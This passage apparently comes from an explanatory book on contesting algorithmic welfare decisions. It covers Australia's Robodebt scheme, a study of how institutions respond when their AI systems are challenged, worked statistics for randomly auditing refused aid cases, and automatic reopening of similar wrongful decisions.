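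Unions can challenge a system on behalf of many members at once. In Houston, the teachers' federation sued over software that scored teachers with a secret formula. In 2017 the school district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not challenge.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that successful individual challenges can achieve little when an agency is free to ignore their implications. From 2015 to 2019, the government compared welfare recipients' benefit claims with their annual income in tax records. If it did not know when they had earned the money, it spread the annual total evenly across 26 fortnights.

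Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits in the second half. The calculation put her income at A$1,000 in every fortnight, even when she earned nothing, so she appeared to owe money. She might have to find payslips from years earlier to prove that she didn't.

In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professer who sat on the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging was not a lawful basis for a debt. An appeal would have risked a ruling that applied to everyone, and the department did not make one. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other people with debts could not cite them. That year Colleen Taylor, who worked on these debts for the government, warned senior officials that people were being wrongly charged.

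| Challenge | What it achieved |
|---|---|
| Carney's tribunal decisions, 2017 | The people who appealed won, and averaging continued |
| Madeleine Masterton's court case, 2019 | The government reduced her debt to zero before a judge could rule |
| Deanna Amato's court case, 2019 | The government conceded that her debt was invalid and stopped relying on averaging alone |
| Class action, 2019 to 2021 | A$112 million in compensation, in addition to refunds |
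| Royal commission, 2022 to 2023 | Evidence that led to a further A$475 million in compensation, agreed in 2025 |

Amato sued as an individual, but Victoria Legal Aid ran her case as a test of the whole scheme, and the court's order was public. The class action followed within days of the government's change of policy. In 2021 Judge Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The government repaid the money it had collected, whether or not people had complained. The royal commission later established that officials had received legal advice in 2014 that averaging would be unlawful unless the law changed.

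The tribunal cases still helped the people who brought them, who got relief long before anyone else got a refund. But the government could concede those few cases and keep collecting from everyone else.

### How institutions respond to a challenge

Conceding single cases is a common tactic among institutions whose AI systems are challenged. For *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) searched a database of AI incidents, research papers and the news for such challenges. They found 87 candidates and kept 43 in which identifiable people made specific demands of those responsible. Robodebt is not among the 43. Three researchers then traced who complained, how the institution responded and what changed.

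Six kinds of response have been identified, including denying responsibility, keeping the system secret and making limited concessions. In Arkansas, software cut home care for nearly half of recipients in 2016. Officials resisted an audit of the software but made exceptions for the people who sued. Court rulings led the state to replace the software in 2019, and a 2023 settlement required damages and detailed explanations for future cuts.

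In Idaho, people sued in 2012 over a formula that set their care budgets, and the state called the formula a trade secret. They then argued that the state had given them no real chance to contest cuts to their budgets, and won a settlement in 2017. The state had still not fully carried out the settlement in 2026, a year after a court found it in contempt. By contrast, the British government withdrew a school grading algorithm within days in 2020. The algorithm had lowered nearly 40 percent of grades, students protested across the country, and teachers' assessments were ready to replace it.

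Pi and colleagues conclude that publicity and a broad coalition are not enough. It also matters whether people can trace the harm to somebody, whether the institution has a workable alternative and whether anyone can enforce a promise. This suggests that appeals are less likely to succeed against an agent chain, where the harm is hard to trace, or against a UN agency, where no court can enforce the result. In Jordan, the cash programme still ranks families by algorithm despite years of criticism.

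The study can't be used to estimate how often challenges succeed, because it covers only challenges that became public and leaves out people who gave up quietly.

In one of the 43 cases, errors were caught mostly before they did harm. Missouri published a new formula for care eligibility before using it, and legal aid groups and an audit found errors. The state delayed the launch, and fewer people lost their benefits than early projections had suggested.

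### Checking refusals at random

An agency can find errors affecting people who never complain by reviewing a random sample of refusals. American states must do this for food assistance, sampling cases they refused or closed as well as those they paid. But the financial penalties depend on payment errors, so a state loses no federal money for a high rate of wrongful refusals.

Suppose an aid agency refused 20,000 households last year. Reviewers visit a random sample of 400 and find that 60 met the criteria.

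estimated error rate = 60 ÷ 400 = 15%

margin of error = 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 400) ≈ 3.5 percentage points

The true rate is probably between 11.5 and 18.5 percent. The 1.96 gives the usual 95 percent level of confidence, which means that about 95 out of 100 such samples would produce a range containing the true rate. The agency therefore wrongly refused about 3,000 households, probably between 2,300 and 3,700. It can reinstate the 60 straight away. If only 40 others had won appeals, the agency would have had little reason to suspect so many errors without the sample.

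The sample has to be random, unlike Telangana's re-check of people who came forward. Missing households can also distort the result. If reviewers could not find 40 of the 400 and the 60 errors were among the other 360, the error rate in the sample could be from 15 percent, if all 40 refusals were right, to 25 percent, if all were wrong.

An overall error rate can also hide a much higher rate in one group. If 20 of the 400 households spoke a minority language and 8 of them had been wrongly refused, the rate for that group would be 40 percent, with a margin of error of about 21 points. The agency would need to sample more of these households before drawing conclusions.

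Reviewers also have to look beyond the agency's own files. If they only repeated the database check, they would confirm the same mistakes, as South Africa's tribunal did. Home visits can reveal errors in the record. Martinelli and Parker (2009) compared what applicants to a Mexican cash programme said they owned with what inspectors found in their homes. Many applicants left out things they owned, but some claimed to have a toilet or running water when they did not, apparently out of embarrassment. An agency that visited only people who qualified, to catch fraud, would miss families who lost aid because they overstated what they had.

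Visits are intrusive, though, and in a war they can be dangerous for everyone involved. At $60 each, 400 visits would also cost $24,000. If the programme pays $40 a month, the 3,000 wrongly refused households together lose $1.44 million a year, so finding even a small share of them would justify the visits.

Random checks of refusals miss everyone who never applied. To include them, researchers have to start from the whole population. Suppose they visit 1,000 homes in a district and find 300 households that meet the criteria. Of these, 200 receive aid, 40 applied and were refused, and 60 never applied. Random checks of refusals could find the 40 who were refused but not the 60 who never applied. In South Africa, the Institute for Economic Justice needed a survey to find eligible people who had never applied.

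Even a list of homes can be out of date where people have fled. The IRC is testing AI and satellite images to find settlements with children who are missing from census records, so that health workers can vaccinate them. Annan writes that this could reach 10 to 20 percent more children, though the pilots in Somalia have not started yet. Satellite images can show where people live but not who qualifies for food aid, so someone would still have to visit and ask them.

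An agency may avoid auditing its AI if it expects bad results. To encourage audits, Caputo (2026) proposes in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that American courts defer more readily to government agencies that have audited their AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. But a judge might then trust a generally accurate system too much when it has wrongly refused one family. Courts could avoid this by deferring to the agency on whether the system is sound overall, while still looking closely at the facts of each appeal.

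### Reopening similar cases automatically

After the audit, about 2,940 wrongly refused households remain unidentified. Visiting all 19,600 remaining households would cost nearly $1.2 million, but the agency might be able to narrow the search if the 60 proven errors share a cause. If 35 of them came from summaries that left out a lost job, for example, the agency could use software to compare every transcript with its summary and send likely omissions to reviewers. It could then check a random sample of the cases the software passed to estimate how many omissions were missed.

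Governments have corrected errors on a large scale without waiting for complaints. When Britain moved people from an older sickness benefit to a new one, officials failed to check whether many of them qualified for extra money because of low income. The government later reviewed about 600,000 cases, including those of people who had not complained, and paid £613 million in arrears to some 118,000 people. It first planned to backdate payments only to October 2014, but agreed to cover the whole period after a charity, the Child Poverty Action Group, took legal action.

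Robodebt's refunds worked similarly, since the government had to look for the debts that had been based on averaging. It could have started the same search in 2017, when it lost before Carney. When a reviewer finds an error that is likely to affect others, a rule could require the agency to search for similar cases by a fixed date or explain publicly why it will not.

Reopening cases can also harm people. The same search may turn up families who received aid by mistake, and an agency that automatically stopped their payments would repeat the original problem. The agency should restore aid quickly when the records clearly support the family, but it should warn people and hear from them before taking aid away. It should also not make families reapply, because those who didn't complain the first time may not reapply either.

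### Does an audit treat people as data?

Being included in an audit doesn't necessarily mean being heard. The agency chooses the sample, decides what counts as an error and may never tell a family why someone came to inspect their roof. Pierluigi and colleagues argue that listening is partly a way of recognising the other person, and that automated sorting can't replace it. Maubert and colleagues want communities to help decide how the technology works from the start.

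In practice, auditors usually compare a decision with the agency's own rule, so they might record the woman with the donated metal roof as correctly refused. They would learn where the roof came from only by asking her.

Relying on people to speak up favours the bold and the well connected. When the budget is fixed, a confident family's successful appeal can take money from a poorer family that also had a good case but didn't appeal. Choosing cases for review at random gives both families the same chance, although that chance is only 2 percent if 400 of 20,000 cases are drawn.

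Auditors could ask each family what the agency had misunderstood, let people decline to answer, and return to tell them the result. They should also record households that the rule excluded even though they are as poor as those receiving aid. If 50 of the 340 correctly refused households were this poor, none would count as an error or win an appeal under the existing rule, but together they would be strong evidence for changing it.
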